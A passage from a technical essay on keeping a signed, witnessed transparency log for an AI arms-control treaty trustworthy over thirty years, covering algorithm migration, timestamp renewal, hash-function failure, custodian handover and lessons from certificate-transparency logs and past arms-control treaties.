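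The parties do not have to agree on one algorithm, because every signer could sign each checkpoint with every algorithm that any party insists on. Each party's verifiers could then require signatures from the algorithms that party trusts. If China wanted its own lattice scheme, with signatures about as large as ML-DSA-44's, the extra signatures would take up less than 4 GB over thirty years.

This arrangement also limits the damage from an algorithm with a hidden weakness. If a state proposed an algorithm that it could secretly break, it could deceive only verifiers that relied on that algorithm alone, and its rivals would also check other signatures. The panel that settles disputes should require every agreed signature, so that neither side can win a dispute with a checkpoint whose only valid signature uses its own algorithm. However, witnesses would have to run software written by a rival,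 and they should keep it on a separate machine from their other keys.

The hash function is harder to share, because whichever signatures the parties choose, they all cover the same SHA-256 root, and the NSA designed SHA-256. A state that objected could ask the custodian to build a second tree from the same records with SM3. The custodian would have to publish that tree as a separate log with its own name, because ML-DSA cosignatures would not cover the second root if it were added as an extra line of the checkpoint. Auditors would then need to check that both logs contained the same records in the same order.

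## Keeping old records checkable for decades

Moving to new signature algorithms protects new checkpoints, but a checkpoint from year 2 of the treaty still has only Ed25519 signatures. If somebody learns to forge those signatures in year 20, the year-2 checkpoint can still count as evidence, provided the parties can show that it existed before anyone could have forged it.

### Renewing a timestamp

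In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone laboratory, proposed a way to prove the age of a digital document. In one version, a timestamping service gives each document's owner a certificate and links the hashes of all the documents it receives into a chain, so that nobody can insert a document later. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its current hash appeared in the New York Times in 2018.

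A timestamp certificate also depends on algorithms that may fail. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed timestamping the document again with a stronger method while the old method is still secure. FedTech's *Time Stamping Eternity* (2010) gives an example. In December 2002 a service called Acme certifies a document using the hash function SHA-1. In 2007 the owner takes the document and its certificate to another service, Bravo, which uses SHA-256. By 2010 SHA-1 may be unsafe, but Bravo's certificate shows that Acme's certificate already existed in 2007, when only Acme could have made it.

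The owner has to submit the document as well as the certificate, because the certificate contains only the document's old hash. If somebody later finds a second document with that hash, a certificate renewed from the old certificate alone would fit both. Haber and Stornetta had said in 1991 that the certificate alone was enough, and the 1992 paper corrected the mistake.

The method assumes that the old algorithm was still secure when the owner renewed, which FedTech admits is "arguably questionable". In this example the algorithm probably was secure, since researchers did not produce a SHA-1 collision until 2017. But a state that discovers an attack may keep it secret, and after the December 2026 disclosures treaty parties could hardly ignore that possibility. They should therefore renew years before they expect an algorithm to fail.

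### Two kinds of renewal

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned the idea into an internet standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. The archive hashes many documents into a Merkle tree and gets a timestamp on the root. It then has two ways to renew the evidence:

```
first timestamp      T1 = stamp(root of a tree built with H)
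timestamp renewal    T2 = stamp(hash of T1)
hash-tree renewal    T3 = stamp(root of a new tree, built with H2,
                                over each document with T1 and T2)
```

Timestamp renewal is enough when the signature algorithm behind T1 is weakening or the timestamping service's certificate is about to expire, and the archive can do it without reading any documents. If the hash function H is weakening, the archive needs hash-tree renewal, which means reading every document and hashing it again, along with its earlier timestamps, using a new function, H2. The archive can delete a document without affecting the proofs for the others, but hash-tree renewal is then impossible for the deleted document.

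The standard makes the archive responsible for noticing when an algorithm is weakening. It also provides a field for old keys and the dates until which each algorithm was considered safe, but no timestamp protects that field. A treaty's key list could have the same problem. If only the current list shows that Ed25519 signatures counted until the end of year 6, four of the five holders of the list keys could change that date in year 25. The custodian should therefore log every version of the key list as an ordinary record.

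Software for both operations already exists. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents them in a widely used cryptography library.

### One signature for the whole log

In an append-only log, each new checkpoint renews the timestamps of all earlier records. Suppose record 1,000,000 entered the treaty log in April of year 2. By January of year 6, when the new ML-DSA keys enter the key list, the log has about 3.85 million records. The log and the witnesses sign the first checkpoint of that year with ML-DSA, and the checkpoint's root commits to record 1,000,000 as firmly as to the newest record. These six signatures renew the protection of five years of records without anyone having to read them.

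A recent checkpoint does not automatically protect an old receipt in an inspector's safe. The receipt contains a year-2 checkpoint with Ed25519 cosignatures, and once those can be forged, it proves nothing by itself. The inspector needs a new inclusion proof that leads to a recent checkpoint, and a custodian with something to hide may refuse to supply one. Each party should therefore keep its own copy of the hashes of all the records. By year 30 these would take up about 740 MB, and anyone who had them could compute a proof for any record. The hashes would not reveal what the records contain, as long as the custodian added random data to records short enough to guess before hashing them.

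The new signatures also do not show when the custodian logged a record. They prove that record 1,000,000 existed by January of year 6, but the April date comes from the witnesses' old cosignatures, which are not part of the tree. The custodian can fix this by logging each cosigned checkpoint as a record in the following hour, so that later checkpoints protect the old dates too. This would add about 263,000 records over thirty years, roughly 1 per cent of the total.

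If a record was not in the log when the old signature algorithm failed, no later signature can show that the record is genuine. Suppose a recording device signed a record with Ed25519 in year 3, but the operator first produced it in year 20, after Ed25519 had been broken. A verifier could not tell whether the signature was 17 years old or had been forged the day before. Similarly, the records of a log that closed early are safe only if somebody put its final checkpoint into a live log before the algorithm failed.

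### Research on post-quantum audit records

Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, analyses the problem for companies that must keep records of what their AI systems did, for example in hospitals and banks. Kao assumes an attacker who copies signed records now and later uses a quantum computer to forge others. The attacker can also delete and reorder stored records, insert new ones, and have the system sign events of their choice, but cannot access the signing key.

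Kao considers a system that hashes each record, signs the hash with a post-quantum scheme and links the records in a hash chain. The paper then proves limits on the attacker's chances:

```
P(false record accepted)              ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)
P(one record fits two events)         ≤ P(hash collision)
P(two different logs, one final hash) ≤ P(hash collision)
```

Only the first limit depends on the signature scheme, so the hash function matters at least as much over the long term. (One step of the first proof treats a second signature on an already signed message as a forgery. That requires a slightly stronger property than the paper assumes, although ML-DSA's designers intended it to have that property.)

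Kao assumes an honest signer, which makes the results less useful for a treaty. A custodian could sign two histories with different final hashes without violating any of the three limits, so the treaty would still need witnesses. The proofs also assume that records have post-quantum signatures from the start. For older records, Kao suggests either signing each one again or building a Merkle tree over a batch and signing its root. Both methods depend on nobody having altered the old records beforehand, which treaty parties could check against the roots they had saved.

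Kao's figures show how much work a tree saves. A processor core makes about five signatures per second with the smallest version of SLH-DSA, so signing 3.85 million old records one by one would take a core almost nine days and add 30 GB of signatures. A log kept as a tree needs only one signature from each signer.

### Preimages and collisions

New signatures do not help if SHA-256 fails, because they cover a SHA-256 root. A hash function can fail in two ways. In a preimage attack, an attacker finds an input that has a given hash, such as the hash of a record already in the log. (When the attacker starts from a known record, cryptographers call this a second-preimage attack, which is about as difficult.) In a collision attack, an attacker finds any two different inputs that share a hash.

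Collisions are much easier to find because the attacker can choose both inputs. With a toy hash of 16 bits, matching one particular record takes about 65,000 attempts, but among just 300 random records there is an even chance that two share a hash. For SHA-256, the approximate numbers of steps are:

| Attack | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage | 2^256 | 2^128 |
| Collision | 2^128 | 2^85, with an enormous quantum memory |

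The preimage figure for quantum computers comes from Grover's search algorithm. transparency.dev also gives 128 bits of strength against quantum collision searches, but Brassard, Høyer and Tapp published a faster method for those in 1997. It needs a quantum memory with about 2^85 entries, which nobody knows how to build. Later versions that need little quantum memory take about 2^102 steps. Neither method is a realistic threat, so a mathematical weakness in SHA-256 is a more likely reason to change hash functions than faster searching.

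A forger would need a preimage attack to replace an honest record from year 2. A collision attack helps only someone who prepares both versions before logging one of them. For example, a data-centre operator could create forbidden and harmless data with the same hash, send the forbidden data through the recording device, and show inspectors the harmless data when they challenged that hash. Leurent and Peyrin did something similar in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), making two identity certificates for different people with the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature on one was also valid for the other.

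A collision attack discovered in year 18 would therefore cast doubt on records made around that time, but not on those from year 2. Some hash-based signatures would also remain secure. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* points out that SPHINCS, the forerunner of SLH-DSA, has a proof that forging a signature requires finding second preimages. The parties might have to replace the log's tree even though the SLH-DSA signatures on it were still secure.

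### How much warning to expect

SHA-1 was the standard hash function for nearly two decades, and its decline is the best available guide.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The US government publishes SHA-1 |
| 2005 | Researchers announce a collision attack of about 2^69 steps, too expensive to carry out |
| 2006 | NIST tells US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and timestamps by the end of 2010 |
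| 2017 | Researchers produce the first collision |
| 2020 | Leurent and Peyrin produce a collision between two inputs with chosen beginnings, and put the cost at $45,000 |
| 2030 | NIST plans to withdraw SHA-1 completely |

The first public SHA-1 collision came twelve years after researchers announced the attack, so people had that long to replace SHA-1. A state could probably have found a collision sooner, so a treaty should count on less than ten years. Many people did not replace SHA-1 in that time. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin found it still in use in the Git version-control system, in DNSSEC and in an older branch of the encryption program GnuPG.

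Preimage attacks have progressed much more slowly than collision attacks. Even MD5, an older function for which the more dangerous kind of collision has been practical since 2009, has only theoretical preimage attacks. NIST's 2012 and 2015 policies banned SHA-1 for new signatures and timestamps but still allowed agencies to check old ones (NIST, 2022). NIST will keep the SHA-1 specification available after 2030 for the same purpose.

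SHA-256 mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions for 28 steps in 2013 and 31 in 2024. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then reached 35, so researchers gained more steps in the last two years than in the previous eleven. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026) estimates that a 36-step collision would take about 2^58 operations, which is feasible. It also describes the first attack on 38 steps, which would take 2^104 operations and is not feasible.

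Preimage attacks reach more steps, but only because they count as successes if they need fewer than 2^256 operations. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended them from 45 steps to 47, the first theoretical progress against SHA-2 in a decade. The full function still has a large security margin, and Valsorda names no hash function among the likely targets of the December 2026 discoveries.

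AI may shorten the warning that comes before an algorithm is broken. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that HAWK, the signature scheme its designers withdrew in July, had survived more than two years of expert review before an Anthropic model found the attack in 60 hours. The computing cost about $100,000. HAWK was much newer than SHA-256, so the two are not fully comparable, but the same project also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes researchers who tested language models on 191 code-breaking tasks, some involving hash functions, and concluded that the models are increasingly capable.

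The treaty parties would probably get several years' warning before a hash function fails, but they should be able to replace it within a year. It would be even safer to build a second tree from year 1 using a different hash function, as suggested earlier for states that prefer their own algorithms. The two trees protect the records only while at least one of the functions is sound. For example, Leurent and Peyrin estimate that finding two inputs that collide under both MD5 and SHA-1 would cost about $720,000, even though the two hashes together are 288 bits long.

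### From year 2 to year 30

Suppose the parties did not build a second tree. In year 18 somebody publishes a collision attack on the full SHA-256 that is still too expensive to run, and the parties decide to move to SHA3-256, which has a different internal design. Record 1,000,000 has already been through the change of signatures in year 6. The change of hash function in year 20 takes more work:

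1. On 1 January the custodian closes the old log, which has about 14.6 million records.
2. An auditor from each bloc reads all the records in order and computes both a SHA-256 root and a SHA3-256 root. The SHA-256 root must match the last cosigned checkpoint. The auditors also check the root in every earlier checkpoint. If records average a kilobyte, an ordinary laptop can do the hashing in minutes.
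3. Both auditors sign a statement that gives the two roots and the number of records.
4. The custodian opens a new log under a new name. Its first 14.6 million records are the old ones in the same order, followed by the old log's last cosigned checkpoint and the auditors' statement. No consistency proof can connect the two trees, so the witnesses cosign the new log only after they have seen the statement.
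5. Data-centre operators rehash the original data behind the records.

The last step is the hardest because many treaty records would be only hashes of data that the operator keeps, and hashing those records again would not protect the data. Inspectors could not read everything, but they could use random challenges like those described earlier, if the checking software computed both hashes from the original data. The parties could avoid this step if, from year 1, every record contained two different hashes of its data, which would add less than a gigabyte over thirty years.

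In year 30, an inspector who wants to check record 1,000,000 needs the following:

| Item | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The record, and the original data if the record is a hash | What the custodian logged |
| A recent checkpoint with the log's signature and three cosignatures | The new log's current root |
| An inclusion proof of about 25 hashes | The record is number 1,000,000 in the new log |
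| The cosigned checkpoint from April of year 2, with its own inclusion proof | The log already had at least 1,000,000 records on that date |
| The first checkpoint of year 6, with its own inclusion proof | The April checkpoint was in the log while Ed25519 was still secure |
| The auditors' statement from year 20, with its own inclusion proof | The old and new logs have the same records in the same order |
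| The current key list and the versions from years 2, 6 and 20 | Which keys and algorithms counted at each date |
| Software that can check Ed25519, ML-DSA and SHA3-256 | Whether the signatures and proofs are valid |

Apart from the software and the original data, all this comes to a few hundred kilobytes. The inspector does not need to compute any SHA-256 hashes, because the auditors have already compared the two trees. An inspector who distrusts the auditors can repeat their work with the full set of records.

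Each bloc should therefore archive every record it is allowed to see, the hashes of the rest, every cosigned checkpoint and every key list. At a kilobyte per record, that is less than 30 GB by year 30. The software may be harder to preserve, because a program from year 2 may not run on any computer used in year 30. The archive should include its source code, a written specification of every format, and sample records with known results, so that engineers can write a new program and test it. Each year, the parties could also check a few records from year 1, which would reveal a missing file while somebody might still have a copy.

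### If a renewal comes too late

Suppose the parties postpone the change of signatures, and in October of year 5 somebody publishes a practical way to forge Ed25519 signatures. The ML-DSA signatures made in year 6 would then prove only what the log contained in year 6, because the custodian could have rewritten the earlier records in the meantime and forged cosignatures to match.

The parties would have to rely on copies of old roots outside the custodian's control. If both blocs kept the printed year-end checkpoints suggested earlier, and their roots for 31 December of year 4 match, every record up to that date is safe. For the first nine months of year 5, they would have to compare the checkpoints that they and the witnesses had saved. A state that disliked a record could claim that somebody had altered those files. Publishing roots more often would leave fewer records open to such disputes.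 Bayer and colleagues suggested daily newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. A treaty body could easily afford to print one root a day.

Changing the hash function late does less harm if only collisions have become practical. Honest records made before collisions were practical are still safe, but a later record may have a second version with the same hash, and the new tree would protect whichever version the custodian supplied. The parties would have to decide when collisions became practical, which is as difficult as choosing a cut-off after a key theft, and look for other evidence about records made since then.

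If preimage attacks became practical before the parties had rehashed the log, even a printed SHA-256 root would no longer prove what the records originally contained. The parties could then trust only records that rival states had kept identical copies of.

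## Handing over a log when its custodian leaves

Copies of the log held by rival parties also matter when a custodian leaves while its key and algorithms are still secure. If the old custodian helps, continuing the log elsewhere is mostly routine. If it refuses, the other parties have only what they had already collected.

### A cooperative handover

Suppose the custodian wants to stop running ai-treaty-log-1 at the end of year 15, when the log's current key, log-e, is due for replacement. The parties choose another body to run a successor log, ai-treaty-log-2.

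1. **Announce.** In January of year 15 the custodian gives the closing time in UTC. The July key list includes the successor's name and public key, so that verifiers have them well before December. The successor and both blocs start copying the old log.
2. **Stop new entries.** At noon on 31 December the custodian stops accepting records. Data centres store later ones locally. At the log's usual rate of about 88 records an hour, a two-day pause leaves about 4,200 waiting.
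3. **Publish a final checkpoint.** The custodian adds everything still in its queue, then a last record which says that the log is closed and gives the hash of the successor's public key. It signs a checkpoint for the resulting 11,540,212 records.
4. **Gather cosignatures.** Three are enough, but the custodian should try to get all five. Each witness then marks the log as closed and refuses any larger checkpoint.
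5. **Compare full copies.** The successor and both blocs each compute the root from their own copy. If one of them gets a different root, the old custodian is still there to supply what is missing.
6. **Open the successor log.** Its first record is the old log's final checkpoint, with all the signatures. Witnesses compare it with the one they saved before they cosign anything.
7. **Update the key list.** A new version gives the old log's final size and root, and declares its key void from that point.

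The first record of the new log would look like this:

```
ai-treaty-log-1
11540212
(final root hash)

— ai-treaty-log-1 (signature made with log-e)
— witness-1 to witness-5 (cosignatures, 31 December Y15)
```

An inspector now needs two inclusion proofs to check a record from year 2. The first, about 24 hashes long, links the record to the old log's final root. The second shows that the new log contains the old log's final checkpoint.

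The successor could instead take over the old tree and keep adding to it under the same name, as in a planned rotation. Consistency proofs would then run across the handover. But the old custodian might still have a key that verifiers with outdated lists accept for that name. Starting a new log under a new name lets verifiers tell the two custodians apart, and the parties can do this even if the old custodian refuses to help. IPng, a network operator, similarly retired its log halloumi2026h2 after a software bug put incorrect data into it, and planned a replacement called halloumi2026h2a.

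Operators of web certificate logs have done several of these steps in the wrong order. DigiCert had not emptied the queue of CT1, the closed log that came back with 1,780 new entries. In *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, Rowley explained that DigiCert had restarted the log only to look something up, and that the software then published the entries still in the queue. Google's copy of the log never included them. Rowley did not know of any standard practice for retiring a log.

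Van Pelt (2026), in *Halloumi2025h2 and Gouda2025h2*, planned to copy two of IPng's logs a week before stopping the software that wrote to them. Valsorda advised stopping the software first, so that the copy would contain the last tree head signed. *Add read-only mode*, rgdd's design note for Sigsum, suggests closing a witnessed log by switching off the functions that receive new entries and new cosignatures. If an operator switched off both before the final checkpoint had received its quorum of cosignatures, verifiers would reject that checkpoint.

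Copying also takes time. On 26 May 2026 Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, gave nine days' notice that the company would switch off several old logs. Valsorda calculated that copying either of the two largest uncopied ones would take about six weeks at the download speed DigiCert seemed to allow. DigiCert postponed shutting those logs down and raised the speed limit, and Valsorda finished in four days. A treaty log is small enough to copy in an afternoon, but a custodian that controls the download speed can slow the copying as much as it likes.

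### What to do with the old key

The parties could transfer the old log key to the successor, destroy it, or declare it void.

| Choice | What the old custodian must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Hand over the key and keep no copy | Two bodies may be able to sign as one |
| Destroy | Erase every copy | Nobody else can confirm it |
| Declare void | Nothing | Verifiers need the new key list |

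Transferring the key is the worst of these options. If a questionable checkpoint turned up later, each custodian could blame the other, and no test could show which of them had signed it. Some secure devices also do not allow keys to be exported. The log software Sunlight can detect a reused key, according to transparency.dev, but it could not detect a copy in another state's safe.

It is better for the departing custodian to destroy its signing key, but it cannot prove to a rival that no copy survives. Inspectors can watch the signing device being shredded, but somebody may have copied the key years before they arrived. An ML-DSA key can be regenerated from a 32-byte secret, which fits on a slip of paper. Even many years without a new signature would not prove that nobody has the key. A device designed never to release its key reduces the doubt only for states that trust the manufacturer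 and everyone who handled the device before it was sealed.

The parties should therefore void the key whether or not anyone destroys it. If voiding had to wait for a destruction ceremony, a custodian could keep its key valid by postponing the ceremony. Once the key is void, any new checkpoint signed with it is invalid, no matter who signed it. A verifier with an old list also has some protection, because honest witnesses will not cosign checkpoints that extend a closed log. The holder of the key could still try to backdate a checkpoint, but would need three witness keys from the right period.

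Destroying the old signing key is still worthwhile as a second precaution. It protects an honest former custodian from having the key stolen, and from suspicion if a forgery appears. Valsorda has noted that operators of the web's logs can remove the key as soon as a log is read-only.

### Two orderly closures

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, recently replaced a whole family of logs called Oak. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explained that the Oak logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. The database for each half-year's log took up 7 to 10 terabytes. The new logs store the tree as ordinary files, which are cheaper to serve and easier to copy.

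Let's Encrypt moved its closing dates so that browsers would fully trust the new logs before the old ones stopped accepting certificates. Oak became read-only in December 2025, a few days later than planned (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). By then certificate authorities were already using the replacements. At the end of January 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the shutdown of the Oak logs for 2025, which Chrome had already marked as rejected. The 2026 logs were to stay readable until the end of February. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated in September 2026, describes the old logs as ones it "formerly ran".

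Geomys, Valsorda's company, was just as careful with its own log, Tuscolo2025h2, but did not coordinate the last step with Chrome. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) records each stage. The log became read-only on 13 January. Its archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item, so Geomys offered it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The log stayed online without interruption until Geomys switched it off on 19 January.

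Sixteen minutes later Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed the log as usable. Valsorda asked what difference it made, since neither a frozen log nor an absent one gains entries. Ayer answered that a new monitor would now have to download the whole archive to check what the frozen log contained. Existing monitors would also raise false alarms, and people might take less notice of real ones. Geomys made the log readable again that day.

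Nobody was in danger, because every certificate in the log had expired. But DeBlasio confirmed that Chrome's policy did not allow an operator to switch off a usable log, or even to stop accepting valid submissions. Chrome was slow to change the log's state because staff did so by hand and in batches. DeBlasio said the team was working on software to reject each log automatically a week after its certificates had expired. Under a treaty, the old log should stay readable until every verifier has the new key list. The parties should agree in advance when verifiers will have the list and when the old log will go offline.

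Verifiers that nobody can update may delay a log's closure for much longer. Sigsum (2021) noted in a rough sketch that details of each new log have to reach everyone, which could be painful for verifiers built into firmware. Apple had already run into this problem. In April 2019, *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates* (Basile, 2019) asked Google and DigiCert to keep several logs open, because some Apple devices had a fixed list of logs and would otherwise lose access to critical services. Ayer objected that others would bear the consequences of Apple's mistake, and suggested that the logs accept only the certificates those devices needed. Apple had prepared for that restriction by January 2020.

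An archived log still needs someone responsible for keeping it. When Let's Encrypt closed two logs in 2024, its notice, *Shutting down Sapling 2023h2 and Oak 2023*, directed readers to Google's copy of one of them but warned that Google had not promised to keep it for any particular length of time. Two years later, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) announced that Google was closing its copies because the Internet Archive now had the data. That transfer worked because a volunteer had built the tools. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) describes files that each hold up to 16.8 million entries, along with the checkpoint and hashes needed to verify them, so the treaty log at the end of year 15 would fit in one file.

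### When a custodian fails

ICANN has planned for operators that cannot or will not continue. Companies called registries run top-level domains such as .com under contract to ICANN, and each must deposit its data with an independent escrow agent. *Data Escrow* (2025), one registry service's compliance statement, describes a schedule of a full copy every Sunday and either a full copy or the changes on each of the other days.

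If a domain registry fails, ICANN can appoint an emergency operator. Under the February 2026 draft of the registry agreement (ICANN, 2026), it may do so when outages pass a set threshold, when the registry asks, or when ICANN decides to move the domain to a new operator. The failing registry must hand over whatever data the emergency operator needs. It also agrees in advance that ICANN may change the domain's entry in the central database, so it cannot block the change by refusing to sign it. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists three organisations on standby, from Canada, China and the United Kingdom. A treaty could likewise keep standby custodians under contract in more than one bloc.

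ICANN does not necessarily act when a registry crosses a threshold, such as having its directory of domain holders down for more than 24 hours in a week. The trade publication Domain Incite reports in *Latest news of the domain name industry* that the Russian registry for .gdn repeatedly exceeded its limits from 2018 onwards and received warnings. ICANN staff explain in *GDD Response to EBERO questions* that they judge each case individually.

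Temporary arrangements can also last for years. The emergency operator Nominet took over .wed, a domain for weddings, in December 2017. The old registry disputed the end of its contract through mediation and arbitration until October 2020. Seven years after the takeover, an auction to find a permanent successor still had not taken place.

The way emergency domain operators handle keys is a poor model for handing over a log. The company behind .desi gave up the domain in July 2023, and ICANN moved it to an emergency operator that October. According to ICANN's *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-end Registry Operator Program* (2023), the transfer would keep nearly 1,900 names working. But Arias (2023), in a notice of the same title, announced that ICANN had removed the record linking the domain's key to the DNS root. Resolvers would accept unsigned answers until the new operator signed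 the domain with its own key. Arias called this the best available option.

Others on the mailing list disagreed. Viktor Dukhovni pointed out that if the old operator had published the new operator's keys alongside its own, the signatures could have stayed valid throughout. Bill Woodcock said that the operator of .wed had been offered such a handover and had ignored the offer. He argued that people who skip the careful procedure for unimportant domains will not know how to follow it for an important one. A treaty log cannot go unsigned during a handover, as a domain can, because an unsigned checkpoint proves nothing.

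Escrow should work better for a log than for a registry. An escrow agent cannot easily tell whether a registry's deposit is complete, but anyone can compute a log's root from the deposited records and compare it with the latest cosigned checkpoint. However, ICANN can enforce a contract against a company, and no treaty body has comparable power over a state.

### When the custodian keeps everything

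In a hostile exit, the custodian keeps the machines, the data and the key, and stops answering requests. It cannot rewrite the cosigned history, but it can withhold any record that nobody else has copied. Three arms-control agreements show what tends to happen to the data.

Iran had accepted extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal, including cameras at workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021 it stopped applying those measures because US sanctions were still in force. It remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated a three-month stopgap under which the equipment would keep recording but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran said it would hand them over if the sanctions were lifted and erase them if not.

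The arrangement lapsed in June 2021 after a one-month extension. That September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the memory cards, which would stay in Iran under joint seal. After an attack on a workshop at Karaj, the recording from a destroyed camera was missing. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and would not be able to restore it.

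Although the IAEA had its own cameras and seals in Iran, it could not see what they had recorded because Iran held the recordings. A signed log would have let the agency authenticate any recordings Iran released years later, but it would not have made Iran release them.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory with agreed cameras, and any member could obtain copies of the images from any flight. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left six months later. It lost access to new images, but members kept the copies they already had.

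Russia demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not pass future images to the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, gave that as one reason for leaving, and withdrew in December 2021. Treaty drafters should therefore decide in advance whether a former member may see records made after it leaves, because one party's departure can otherwise lead to another's.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required each side to send the other detailed data twice a year, along with notifications of movements and changes. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Russia then suspended its participation, which the United States called legally invalid, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the treaty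 expired on 5 February 2026, each side still had all the data it had received, but that data had been going out of date for three years.

Data that had already been shared survived in the Open Skies and New START cases, but the data Iran kept at home did not reach the inspectors. In the New START and Iranian cases, the flow of data stopped without a formal withdrawal, so an emergency procedure triggered only by a withdrawal notice would not have started.

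### What the law requires of a state that leaves

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for withdrawing from a treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Arms-control treaties usually have a withdrawal clause with a shorter notice period, such as three months in New START and six in Open Skies.

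A state that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound by the treaty until the notice takes effect. A custodian that gives six months' notice therefore still owes the other parties six months of records, and the handover should be completed within that time.

Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from further performance but does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" already created by carrying out the treaty. A state that exceeded a training limit in year 14 and left in year 15 would still be responsible for the breach. The other parties would also have a strong case for keeping the records they received and using them as evidence.

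It is less clear whether duties to keep and produce the original data behind the hashes continue after a state withdraws. If a data-centre operator must store the data for thirty years and produce them when inspectors challenge a hash, the departing state could argue that this is further performance, which ends on the day it leaves. Its rivals could reply that their right to challenge a year-14 record arose in year 14, before the state left. Both readings are arguable, but the parties can avoid the dispute by writing into the treaty that these duties continue for a fixed number of years after withdrawal. Article 70 allows this because it applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise.

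While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 requires parties to refrain from acts that would tend to obstruct its resumption, and deleting the log would probably count as one. These rules help the remaining parties establish that a state broke its obligations, and perhaps justify countermeasures, but they don't transfer the data to anyone else.

### The witnesses who remain

A departing bloc can take its witnesses with it as well as the log. Suppose there are five witnesses, two from each of two blocs and one neutral. If one bloc leaves, three witnesses remain, and a quorum of three needs all of them. Any one of them can then block every checkpoint by refusing to sign or by breaking down.

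The table assumes that each witness is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The fourth column shows how many dishonest witnesses a custodian would need to obtain quorums for two conflicting histories.

| Witnesses | Quorum | Refusals that block | Dishonest witnesses needed | Hours a year without a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
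| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 260 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

It is better to replace the missing witnesses and keep the quorum at three than to lower it to two. Lowering it would let the log resume, and it would still take two dishonest witnesses to forge cosignatures on their own. But verifiers would have to learn of the change through a new key list, and if they applied the lower quorum to old checkpoints, a thief could forge those with fewer stolen keys.

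The neutral witness has unusual power in the meantime. The departing bloc has the log key and two witnesses, so it could continue the old log with a full quorum if the neutral witness helped. The other bloc could use the same witness to start the successor log. If the neutral witness cosigned both, the treaty would have two rival records, each valid under the old witness list.

More neutral witnesses would help. Let each bloc run b witnesses and let m be neutral, where m is odd. The smallest quorum that makes any two quorums share a witness is just over half of the total:

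```
witnesses at the start            n = 2b + m
quorum                            q = b + (m + 1)/2
left after one bloc leaves        b + m
spare witnesses after the exit    (b + m) − q = (m − 1)/2
```

The number of spare witnesses after a bloc leaves depends only on m, the number of neutral witnesses. With one neutral witness there is no spare, and with three there is one. With two witnesses per bloc and three neutral ones, the quorum would be four out of seven. If one bloc left, five witnesses would remain, one more than the quorum, and the three neutral witnesses could not form a quorum alone. Finding three institutions that both blocs consider neutral is the difficult part.

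The key list has a more serious version of the same weakness. Issuing a list requires four of the five key holders, so if a bloc takes away two list keys, the remaining three holders cannot issue one. They could not add the successor's key, replace the lost witnesses or declare the old log key void.

### Arrangements to make before anyone leaves

The parties can solve the problem with the key list while they are still cooperating. In this example, A and B are the holders in one bloc, C and D are the holders in the other, and E is the neutral holder. Each July, when the holders sign the regular list, they also prepare an exit list for each bloc. The list for C and D's departure removes their list keys and witnesses, voids the old log key, and names a standby custodian and two reserve witnesses. It also sets a threshold of three until the parties appoint new holders.

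C signs this exit list in advance, and a neutral depositary keeps the signature. If the bloc leaves, A, B and E add their signatures. The exit list is then signed by four holders on the old list and three on the new one, so even a device in storage would accept it under The Update Framework's rule. If the depositary released C's signature too early, the other three holders could expel a bloc, so the conditions for release need to be exact. Each exit list also goes out of date when the next regular list appears, so the holders have to prepare new ones every year.

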